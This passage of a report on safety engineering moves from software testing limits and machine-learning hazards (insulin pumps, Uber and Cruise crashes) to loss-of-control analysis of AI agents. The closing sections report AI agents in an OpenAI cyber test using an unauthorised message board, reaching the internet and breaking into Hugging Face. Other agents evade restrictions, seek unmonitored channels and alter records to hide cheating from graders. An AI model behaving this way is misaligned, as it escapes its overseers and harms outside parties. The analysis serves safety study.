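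The result would also apply only to inputs like those in the test. AECL's quality assurance manager told Therac-25 users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show only that the software failed less than once in about 900 hours when used by people who typed like those who had been using it.

Butler and Finelli considered whether testers could save time by tracking how reliability improves as programmers remove faults. They extended the trend from one real program and estimated that the program would reach the reliability target after about 17 corrections. Finding the last fault would take around 22 billion test cases. If the program normally handled one input a minute, running those cases would take 42 years, even at 1,000 times the normal speed.

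Running several versions of a program does not solve the testing problem either. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 90 million hours. If not, the rate could be anything from zero to about once in 100 hours. Testers would again need billions of hours to prove that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours.

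These calculations show that testing can't prove extremely low failure rates, but it can support more modest claims. If the inputs are realistic, 3,000 hours of testing without a failure demonstrates a failure rate below one in 1,000 hours. A manufacturer can use that figure for software backed by an independent interlock.

### Matching rigour to severity

Standards therefore tend to specify how developers build and check software, rather than require a failure rate. The US military standard grades each software function by how severe a mishap it could contribute to and how much control it has. Software gets the strictest grade if it controls dangerous equipment, nobody can intervene, and a mistake could kill someone. Developers then have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. For the lowest grade of software that still affects safety,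 they only have to do the safety tests.

Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, works in a similar way. If an error could contribute to a major failure condition, tests must run every statement in the code. If it could contribute to a catastrophe, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "stop the dose if glucose is low or the reading is old", testers would have to show that a low reading stops the dose even if the reading is recent, and that an old reading stops it even if glucose is normal.

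Checking software during development catches many coding mistakes, but nobody can convert the amount of checking into a number of failures per hour. Checking also gives less protection against a bad requirement, since developers can carefully confirm that code meets a requirement that is itself wrong. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle a situation. They regard the Therac-25 as unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board praised that project's thorough documentation, although it left out the rocket's flight path.

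### Missing, late and wrong data

Analysts can use guide words to find gaps in requirements without first listing the ways software can fail. The table applies four guide words to the insulin controller's command for the pump to deliver two units.

| Guide word | What could happen | Effect | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Interference blocks the command | The controller counts two units that the patient never received, and holds back later doses | Count a dose only when the pump confirms it |
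| Late | The command waits 40 minutes in a queue | Insulin arrives after glucose has fallen | Reject any command more than a minute old |
| Wrong | The pump receives "20" instead of "2.0" | The patient gets ten times the dose | Refuse any single dose above a fixed limit |
| Repeated | The controller misses the confirmation and sends the command again | The patient gets two doses | Number each command and act on each number once |

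The same questions would have applied to Ariane's inertial units. An analyst who asked what the main computer would do with a wrong message might have discovered that it could mistake a diagnostic pattern for flight data. But a message can contain a vast range of wrong values, so the results still depend heavily on which ones the team thinks to try. The team may also overlook messages that have nothing to do with dosing.

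In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of a phone app that worked with its t:slim X2 insulin pump. According to a US Food and Drug Administration bulletin, the app could crash and the phone would relaunch it, sometimes repeatedly. Each cycle added to the Bluetooth traffic between phone and pump, which could drain the pump's battery and shut the pump down early. The patient would then receive no insulin and could develop ketoacidosis.

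An FMEA of the pump would normally include a flat battery, with a failure rate based on how batteries age and how much power the pump uses. But that rate would no longer apply once a new app changed how often the phone contacted the pump. An analyst who applied the guide word "more" to the Bluetooth messages could have found the problem without knowing why the app might crash.

The recall covered 85,863 devices, and the FDA had received reports of 224 injuries by 15 April, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. The trade magazine 24x7 reports 107 confirmed adverse events, with two hospital admissions and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. Tandem warned on 9 August that batteries might still be running down after users installed a corrected version, 2.7.1, according to FDA's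 *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*. It released another correction, version 2.8.2, on 20 August.

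## What hazards does a learned component add?

The programmers who repaired Tandem's app could read its instructions and rewrite the faulty ones. A learned component has no such instructions, because engineers fit its behaviour to data. They choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, often millions, and run a program that adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs closely match a set of examples. The component is still software and its faults are still systematic, but analysts cannot find them by reading the code.

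Suppose the insulin manufacturer adds a learned component that predicts glucose an hour ahead from recent readings, doses and meals. Engineers fit it to records of 100,000 nights, and the controller then doses according to the prediction instead of the current reading. (All figures for the system are again illustrative.)

One evening the patient plays a hard football match. Muscles keep taking glucose out of the blood for hours after heavy exercise, but only 1,000 of the recorded nights followed heavy exercise. At 1 a.m. the sensor correctly reads 150 milligrams per decilitre. Without more insulin, glucose would fall to 90 by 2 a.m. The predictor gives 180, which would have been about right on most other nights with similar readings. The controller orders 1.4 units of insulin to bring glucose from the predicted 180 down to the target of 110. That dose is enough to lower the patient's glucose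 from 90 to 20.

The low-glucose alarm uses the sensor, so it will still sound at 70 mg/dL. By then the insulin is in the body and can't be removed, so the patient has to wake up and eat.

### Behaviour without a full specification

A reviewer can compare hand-written software with its specification line by line. The predictor's specification might require its output to be within 50 milligrams of the true value without giving a method for calculating it. If the engineers had known a formula that worked for every combination of readings, doses, meals and exercise, they would have written it down and not needed the records.

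Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe a similar predictor for ships that run on hydrogen in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. The predictor forecasts how the gas will spread if it leaks during refuelling. They consider it arguably impossible to guarantee that a learned system will perform well in operating conditions it has not encountered.

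The coverage tests that aviation requires for written code lose most of their value for a learned component. A predictor may run the same few lines of arithmetic on every input, so data from a single night could exercise every statement in the program. But the quality of its predictions depends on the fitted numbers. An FMEA worksheet with a row for each number would not help, because no single number has a separate function that could fail.

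Methods that start from the output still work with a learned component. An analyst can put "the prediction is far too high" into a fault tree, or apply guide words to the prediction as to any other message. The difficulty is in the next step, finding the conditions that make the prediction wrong.

### An average that hides the dangerous nights

Suppose 1% of nights follow heavy exercise. The predictor makes a dangerous error on 20% of those nights and on 0.1% of the rest.

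| | Nights | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After heavy exercise | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| All other nights | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 2,990 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the predictor is right on 99.7% of nights, but two thirds of its errors fall on the 1% of nights that follow hard exercise. A patient who trains hard every other evening would get a dangerous prediction about one night in ten. A tester who checked 300 nights chosen at random would have a 55% chance of seeing no exercise-related errors.

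A second predictor would help less than the average suggests. If two predictors erred independently, both would be wrong on about nine nights in a million (0.00299²). But nights after exercise are hard for both. Even if their errors were independent within each kind of night, the figure would be

(0.01 × 0.20²) + (0.99 × 0.001²) ≈ 401 in a million

That is about 45 times as many. Knight and Leveson suspected the same of their students' programs. Two predictors fitted to the same records would probably do even worse, because their data would have the same gaps.

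### When the world or the model changes

The average error rate also depends on who uses the pump. If a summer of good weather raised the share of nights that follow heavy exercise from 1% to 10%, the average would rise from 0.3% to 2.1% with no change to the predictor.

The manufacturer may also retrain the predictor, which means fitting it again to newer records. Retraining can change all the fitted numbers at once, so its effects are harder to trace than those of a correction to a line of ordinary code, where programmers can often find which functions depend on that line. Suppose the new version errs on 0.02% of ordinary nights but on 23% of nights after exercise. The average error rate falls from 0.30% to 0.25%, so a release test based on the average would approve a version that is more dangerous for anyone who exercises. Engineers therefore need to repeat on the new version any tests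 they relied on to close a hazard report.

### Wrong without a fault signal

The predictor produces a plausible number for almost any input, so a wrong prediction of 180 looks the same on the screen as a correct one. A broken sensor, by contrast, often sends nothing or a value impossible in a living patient, and a faulty program may crash.

Engineers can design a model to give a range with each prediction. Flehmig and colleagues did this for hydrogen so that operators could judge how far to trust each forecast. They report that the ranges were well calibrated, meaning that the true value fell inside them about as often as it should. This is useful, but calibration can be an average. A range intended to contain the true glucose level on 95% of nights could miss it after every evening of heavy exercise and still count as well calibrated, if it contained the true level on 96% of the other nights.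 The hydrogen results also come from experiments in a rectangular channel, because the researchers knew of no open data for the room on a ship where the tanks connect.

The design therefore keeps the predictor out of the safety function. If hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration, a conventional controller shuts down refuelling regardless of the forecast. This follows ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems, which suggests three arrangements that engineers can combine: a conventional backup, fixed limits on what the AI may command, or several learned components whose outputs are combined by vote.

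The insulin manufacturer could not separate its predictor so completely, because the predictor helps to set the dose, but it could put a fixed limit on insulin given based on a prediction. With an overnight limit of half a unit an hour, the dose after the football match would have lowered the patient's glucose from 90 to 65 instead of to 20. The drawback is that glucose would stay high for longer on nights when a prediction of 180 was right.

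### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car makers have a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Their older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification leaves something out or the sensors and algorithms are not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency, and a circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. For the glucose predictor, heavy exercise is a triggering condition. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee.

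The standard sorts the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas. The table applies them to the insulin system.

| Area | Example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | An ordinary dinner and a quiet evening | Confirm by testing that the system is safe |
| Known, hazardous | Heavy exercise before bed | Change the design, restrict its use, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
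| Unknown, hazardous | A new medicine that lowers glucose, which nobody on the team has considered | Search for such scenarios |
| Unknown, not hazardous | The patient sleeps in a hammock, and the predictions stay accurate | Nothing urgent |

Those nights belonged in the third row until someone connected the errors with exercise. Suppose engineers test the predictor separately on nights after exercise, alcohol, illness and long flights, and discover the 20% error rate. Exercise is now a known hazard, so those nights move to the second row. The engineers add a button that patients press to report exercise, which switches the controller to a low fixed rate of insulin for the night. Once tests show that this works, nights when the patient presses the button move to the first row, but nights when the patient forgets stay in the second.

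Nobody can measure how many unknown hazardous scenarios are left. Engineers look for them with guide words, expert reviews, incident records, simulations with random variations, and long trials in ordinary use. As with the Shuttle's flights, a long trial without trouble cannot rule out a rare danger. Its results also apply only if future nights resemble those in the trial.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends the two older standards to learned components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce than a full standard and more provisional. The document's most distinctive addition is to set safety requirements for data sets, much as engineers do for physical parts. Engineers use the vehicle's safety requirements to work out what the learned component must achieve, then specify what the training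 and test data must contain. They analyse how the component's errors could cause harm, monitor it after release, and set out their evidence in a structured argument that the component is safe enough.

For the glucose predictor, such a requirement might be:

*The test data must include at least 300 nights after heavy exercise, and the predictor must make no dangerous error on any of them.*

Passing this test would show with 95% confidence that the error rate after exercise was below about 1%. A random sample would need around 30,000 nights to include 300 that followed exercise, so deliberately collecting those nights requires far less data. But someone must first think of testing for exercise, and neither document can supply the conditions that matter for a particular product.

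### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. A car at that speed needs about 135 feet to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard its system could brake.

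The system kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
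| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It either treated her as stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, predicted that she would travel along that lane. The car still had room to stop 2.5 seconds before impact.

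The system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Machine learning accounts for only part of the danger. Unstable classifications are to be expected from a developing system that relies on machine learning, but engineers decided to discard the tracking history whenever an object's classification changed. An analyst could have found this hazard by asking what would happen if the classification kept changing, without knowing why it changed.

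Some people at Uber knew that pedestrians might cross in the middle of a block, but the software did not allow for it. Uber trained its safety drivers to deal with jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they occasionally met them. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Past accident records would not have revealed the gap in the software. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

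The safeguards also failed. When the system detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then, hard braking could only have made the crash less severe, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that case, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

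Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. During the actual trip, Uber's system recorded no sensor or system failure.

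After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history when a classification changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and causing serious injuries.

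Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The main steps, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her, were these:

1. About 7.7 seconds before impact, a learned component predicted that the woman, who was crossing in front of the car, would be out of its lane in time. The car accelerated towards her, and she did leave the lane in time.
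2. At 4.8 seconds, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the system did not consider that the two might collide.
3. At 2.9 seconds, the Nissan hit her. The car's tracking of her soon became intermittent.
4. At 0.78 seconds, she entered the car's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the car did not send a braking command for another half-second.
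5. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its collision software classified this as a side impact.
6. The car came to a stop, and a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over. It stopped again only after its software detected that a wheel was slipping. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout.

The missing hazard was that the car might move after a collision while a person was underneath it. Cruise had intended the pullover as a safeguard to get a damaged car out of traffic. In STPA, pulling over with somebody under the car is an unsafe control action. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff, who connected within five seconds but found it already moving.

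Few analysts would have written down the full sequence in advance, and Cruise employees considered it too far-fetched to plan for. Koopman quotes them calling it an "insane hypothetical". But an analyst could have found the hazard without imagining the Nissan, by asking when it would be dangerous to pull over after a collision. A person trapped under the car is one of the more obvious answers.

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 copies of the driving software, Cruise estimates that this problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles before the accident, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At the estimated rates, there was only a 5% to 39% chance of even one such collision in five million miles, so Cruise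 could not have relied on driving to find the hazard. But a fleet of a million cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would have between 100 and 1,000 such collisions annually.

The hazard's description may also be too narrow. Cruise says the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Koopman points out that a remote operator saw the woman on the car's bonnet, so she was not lying flat when it hit her. A more useful entry would cover any case in which the car moves after a collision before it has located everyone it may have hit. Koopman's account is limited because Exponent's report is heavily redacted and both reports come from a company that wanted to regain its regulators' trust.

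The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also investigated Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall dealt with what the cars did after a collision but did not change how they predicted what people in the road would do.

In a more recent case, a driverless Waymo car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January 2026, and the NTSB lists all aspects of the crash as under investigation. Until investigators determine a cause, nobody can say whether Waymo's design failed to account for a hazard or whether the car did as well as any driver could have.

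### Published lists of machine-learning failures

Several organisations have published lists of ways learned systems go wrong. Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) has 17 entries, 11 of them attacks. The other six need no attacker and include incomplete testing and distributional shift, in which the inputs come to differ from the training data.

In 2025 Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*. The paper classifies failures in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those that other AI systems already had. Its entries include misread instructions, fabricated answers, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored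 notes.

Such lists work well as prompts. A team that applied "distributional shift" to the glucose predictor would ask how a patient's nights might differ from those in the records, and a doctor in the room would probably mention exercise. The team has to supply that answer itself, just as it has to think of an air bubble when given the guide word "more". Security entries are also useful because engineers who study accidents may not think about attackers.

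Lists of machine-learning failure modes cannot replace the hardware catalogues that engineers use in FMEA, because nobody can give a general failure rate for distributional shift. One glucose predictor's error rate rose sevenfold when its users exercised more, so even a carefully measured rate would apply only to one version of one model with one group of users.

The entries also mix causes with effects. Memory poisoning is a cause, while a fabricated answer is an effect that users see and that may have many causes. A team that filed incidents under these headings could make the same mistake the insulin manufacturer made with "sensor reads high".

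A team also can't treat a list of hazards as complete. In Tempe, the system discarded the woman's tracking history, and in San Francisco, the car pulled over immediately. Both were faults in the design around the learned component. Someone could have filed either accident under "incomplete testing" afterward, but no one would have found the missing scenario from that heading beforehand.

The table compares the three kinds of component.

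| | Hardware | Written software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of failure modes | Mostly wear, damage and physical chance | Mistakes in requirements, design or code | Gaps in the data, poorly chosen training goals, and conditions unlike the training data |
| Is the list finite? | Nearly, for a simple part | Not in practice, though reviewers can inspect the code | Not in practice, and inspection reveals little |
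| Rate data | Often available from tests and returned parts | Valid only for a stated pattern of use, and impractical for very rare failures | Valid only for one version and one mix of inputs |
| Independence | Often reasonable between separate copies, apart from common causes | None between copies, partial between different versions | None between copies, and different models may err on the same hard inputs |
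| Warning signs | Often noise, heat, drift or a lost signal | Sometimes a crash or an error message | Often none, because a wrong output looks normal |
| Change after release | Gradual wear | When someone changes the code or the conditions of use | When the conditions of use change, or when retraining alters many outputs at once |

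## Can hazard analysis cover general-purpose AI systems and agents?

The glucose predictor performs one task, so an analyst can at least ask when its prediction would be dangerously wrong. A general-purpose AI system, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed task. The same model may answer a medical question, write a program, or work for hours as an agent on a company's computers.

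Most methods of hazard analysis start with information that is missing for general-purpose AI systems. Aircraft manufacturers begin with a list of functions, but nobody can list the functions of a system that attempts whatever its users type. A general-purpose model may also meet any situation that people can put into words, so its developers can't describe its operating conditions the way car makers describe roads and weather. They discover much of what the model can do by testing it after training, whereas engineers choose how fast an insulin pump can run. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere, or how several AI systems will behave together.

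An analyst can avoid part of the difficulty by studying one use at a time. Suppose the insulin manufacturer lets a coding agent change its dosing software. The losses stay the same, and anyone can write down a hazard such as "every pump is running a dosing rule that no person has checked" without understanding the model. The company that trained the model has a harder task because it doesn't know who all its customers will be or what they will ask for.

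### Starting from named risks

Developers mostly start from catastrophes that experts already fear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will manage severe risks. The companies choose a few kinds of harm in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and test how much each new model could contribute to them. They apply stricter safeguards to more capable models. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

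The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also starts from a list of risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign it are also expected to look for other risks. Touzet and colleagues note that the code also calls for risk modelling, which means working out how each risk could lead to harm and how likely that is.

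*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's definition of loss of control, which covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible origins listed in the definition, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, are all things a model might be or do. The definition does not mention other factors that could cost people control, such as a slow review process or confusion over who may switch a model off.

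A short list of named risks helps a developer decide which specialists to hire, lets outsiders compare companies, and keeps the worst outcomes from getting lost among thousands of entries, as they did on the Shuttle's critical items list. But Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. A high score for finding software flaws shows what a model could do, but not who would use it, against whom, or what would stop them. Touzet and colleagues also find that published scenarios tend to cover one kind of risk and rarely follow it through to the harm.

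The alternative is to analyse the whole organisation, including its staff, its tools and its rules for using the model.

| | Named risks | Hazard analysis of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Catastrophes that experts already fear | Losses, and who can give which commands |
| Typical question | Could the model help someone make a weapon? | Can staff stop an agent before its changes take effect? |
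| Typical evidence | Test scores | Delays, exceptions to rules, lines of authority |
| Likely gap | Harm caused by the developer's own routines | Harm outside the boundary that the analysts drew |

### Tracing how people could lose control

Barrett and colleagues use STPA to sort the many things researchers mean by "loss of control". They consider the simplest arrangement, in which people supervise a working system that contains an AI model, and then examine how the features of AI could undermine each part of the control loop.

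Some of the scenarios would have been familiar at NASA. Managers relax a safety rule because no accident has happened yet, or they see the danger but keep the system running because the business depends on it. Other scenarios are more specific to AI. Supervisors may underestimate a model because nobody tested for one of its abilities or because it concealed one during the tests. Training may have rewarded something close to the intended goal, and the tests may not distinguish between the two. A model may also ignore a command. This is not necessarily a malfunction, since obeying a mistaken command could put the system into a hazardous state.

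Barrett and colleagues turned these scenarios into a table of prompts, to be used much like HAZOP's guide words. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and reported that the method was straightforward to apply. The test was weak because they applied their own prompts and did not compare the results with those of another method. They do not claim to have found every route to loss of control, and they leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's. They also excluded interactions among several AI agents, which proved very important seven months later.

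### One coding agent, three methods

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. The company is based on published frameworks, risk reports, laws and research, and has a reasonable set of safeguards: restricted computing environments, automated monitoring, and human review of the agent's code. The paper applies three methods to find how people could still lose control.

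The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for missing controllers, commands and feedback in a written description of how a system should run. It produced about 50 items. Four important tasks had no named owner in the public documents: deciding what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. Someone at a real company may well do each of these jobs, but an outsider cannot check. The documents also describe tools that enforce rules, such as which commands an agent may run, but not who writes and updates those rules.

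Carlucci and colleagues add that the documents name someone who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may restrict it. Their own table of controllers makes this less clear, because it lists restricting deployment among the decisions of the company's safety officer.

Using STPA, the second method, the team examined seven commands and listed 22 unsafe control actions. They highlighted an order to shut down an agent that comes after the agent has done harm. The order may come late because staff need approval before they act or because the warning sits in a queue. In the scenario, a person sees flagged work about 30 minutes after the agent finishes.

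Suppose the insulin manufacturer's agent works for eight hours and makes a harmful change at the end of the first hour. If monitoring begins only when the agent finishes, a person sees the warning seven and a half hours after the change. Cutting the time between the start of monitoring and the warning from 30 minutes to 15 would barely help. The manufacturer would have to check the work while the agent was running, or hold back every change until someone had reviewed it.

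A language model drafted about 250 scenarios for this part of the work, and a second copy of the model sorted them into 35 general types. In one type, programs that the agent started keep running after staff shut the agent down. In another, staff stop an agent that was behaving normally, and colleagues become slower to trust the next warning. The team checked the drafts but warns that using a language model may have skewed the set of scenarios.

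Analysts using the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), describe work as a set of linked activities and examine how ordinary variation in them could combine to cause harm. FRAM best explains how safeguards gradually become less effective. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions, delete monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is sensible, but they all result from the same pressure to work faster, and they all loosen control.

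A calculation shows why it matters that the safeguards weaken together. Suppose the insulin manufacturer has three independent checks on the agent's code, and each misses one in ten harmful changes.

| State of the checks | Harmful changes that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All three miss one in ten | 1 |
| One has slipped to missing three in ten | 3 |
| All three have slipped to missing three in ten | 27 |

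Safeguards can also go out of date suddenly, when the company replaces the model but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. Reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's later work against its earlier code and tests. The agent also explains each change, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may check only whether the code matches it.

Carlucci and colleagues did not measure an accident rate, and they chose not to rank their findings because it is impossible to tell from public documents how often each one occurs. FRAM in particular is designed for observing people at work, but the team had only descriptions of how the work should be done. The findings are therefore possibilities for a developer to check against its own records. The team also decided against fault trees, reasoning that they trace accidents to failed components. This is too harsh, since the overdose tree earlier could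 include an uneaten meal, which is not a failed component, and Touzet and colleagues argue that engineers can adapt fault trees to AI.

The choice of losses is a more serious limitation. The study lists six, including stolen intellectual property, damaged reputation, lost revenue and loss of control over the company's own code. All six are losses to the developer, so harm to anyone else counts only indirectly, for example as a legal problem. Carlucci and colleagues explain that society is a separate stakeholder and that mixing its losses with the developer's would make the analysis too diffuse. But an analyst who works backward from these six losses is not directly searching for ways the system could injure outsiders.

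### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, without anyone directing them to, they communicated through an unauthorised message board, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

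*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their report is therefore little help in judging how staff responded to earlier warnings.

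The reports from August do not establish whether OpenAI's published documents had listed a test run harming an outside party as a hazard. OpenAI's technical report lists risks that the test environment's controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled outbound network activity, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility of a model's actions on the network. These are close to the hazard, but they describe traffic and leave out the people it might harm. OpenAI could still have covered outsiders elsewhere, such as in its Preparedness Framework or the documents that accompany its models.

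Some of the causes were already public, but recording a cause does not ensure that anyone works out every loss it could lead to. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI had reported in March that its coding agents sometimes called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. In April, Anthropic had conceded that models would find unmonitored channels.

The incident also shows a weakness in starting from named risks. OpenAI was testing for a recognised danger, cyberattack, and the test itself became the dangerous operation. A capability score could not have revealed this, because it measures the model and not the test conditions. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The hazard reports described earlier can record a system's operating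 mode, and "cyber test with reduced safeguards" deserved its own report.

The choice of tasks did too. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had no way to succeed and no instruction to give up kept trying other routes. Carlucci and colleagues include tasks beyond what the developer has validated the system to do among their eight hazards.

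OpenAI also had warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the board signified |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the cyber test | They advised that there was no need to stop it |
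| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They closed the routes they had found, rebuilt the service, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to its agents the next day |

The response on 5 July resembles NASA's response to the 1988 flight that lost a tile. Engineers fixed the source they had found, but the wider hazard remained. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but by 8 July the agents had made another by a different method.

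In STPA's terms, staff withheld a stop command on 27 June and ended a pause too soon on 7 July. The STPA table by Carlucci and colleagues includes a withheld stop command but has no entry for anything that ended too soon. Pausing was not one of the seven commands they examined, even though their STECA analysis had found that the public documents did not clearly give anyone the power to pause. It is easy to match an accident to a list of unsafe actions afterwards, and their scenario concerned a coding agent, not a cyber test. Still, this is a clear case where a command was missing from the diagram and so nobody looked for an unsafe use of it.

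### Systems that respond to their safeguards

STPA assumes that analysts can write down the information a controller needs about the process it controls. They can do this for a pump because installing an alarm does not change how the pump behaves, but a capable agent might change its behaviour in response to a new safeguard. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that takes its title from a book by Leveson, argues that AI can act on every level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. An agent could falsify the logs that its supervisors read or copy itself to a computer they don't monitor. AI could also weaken oversight without deceiving anyone, because as it takes over research work, fewer employees are left to notice and report problems.

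The July tests offer some evidence for this concern. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to alter their own records to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors actually use, and it saw little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. FRAM would not have covered even these attempts, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

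An agent that searches for weaknesses also undermines the arithmetic of fault trees. Suppose an attempt to get past a set of safeguards succeeds only once in 10,000 tries. If 1,200 agents each make ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes independent attempts. Agents that share what they learn would probably do better, and one success may be enough for all of them.

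Analysts may also fail to imagine what a system could do. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame between two teams over a group of surveillance drones that one person supervises with the help of AI. The defenders used a version of STPA adapted to deliberate attacks. They failed to anticipate 11 of the 21 attacks the other team proposed, and ten of the 21 succeeded at least in part. The defenders also left a hazard as ordinary as "Drone becomes uncontrollable" off their list.

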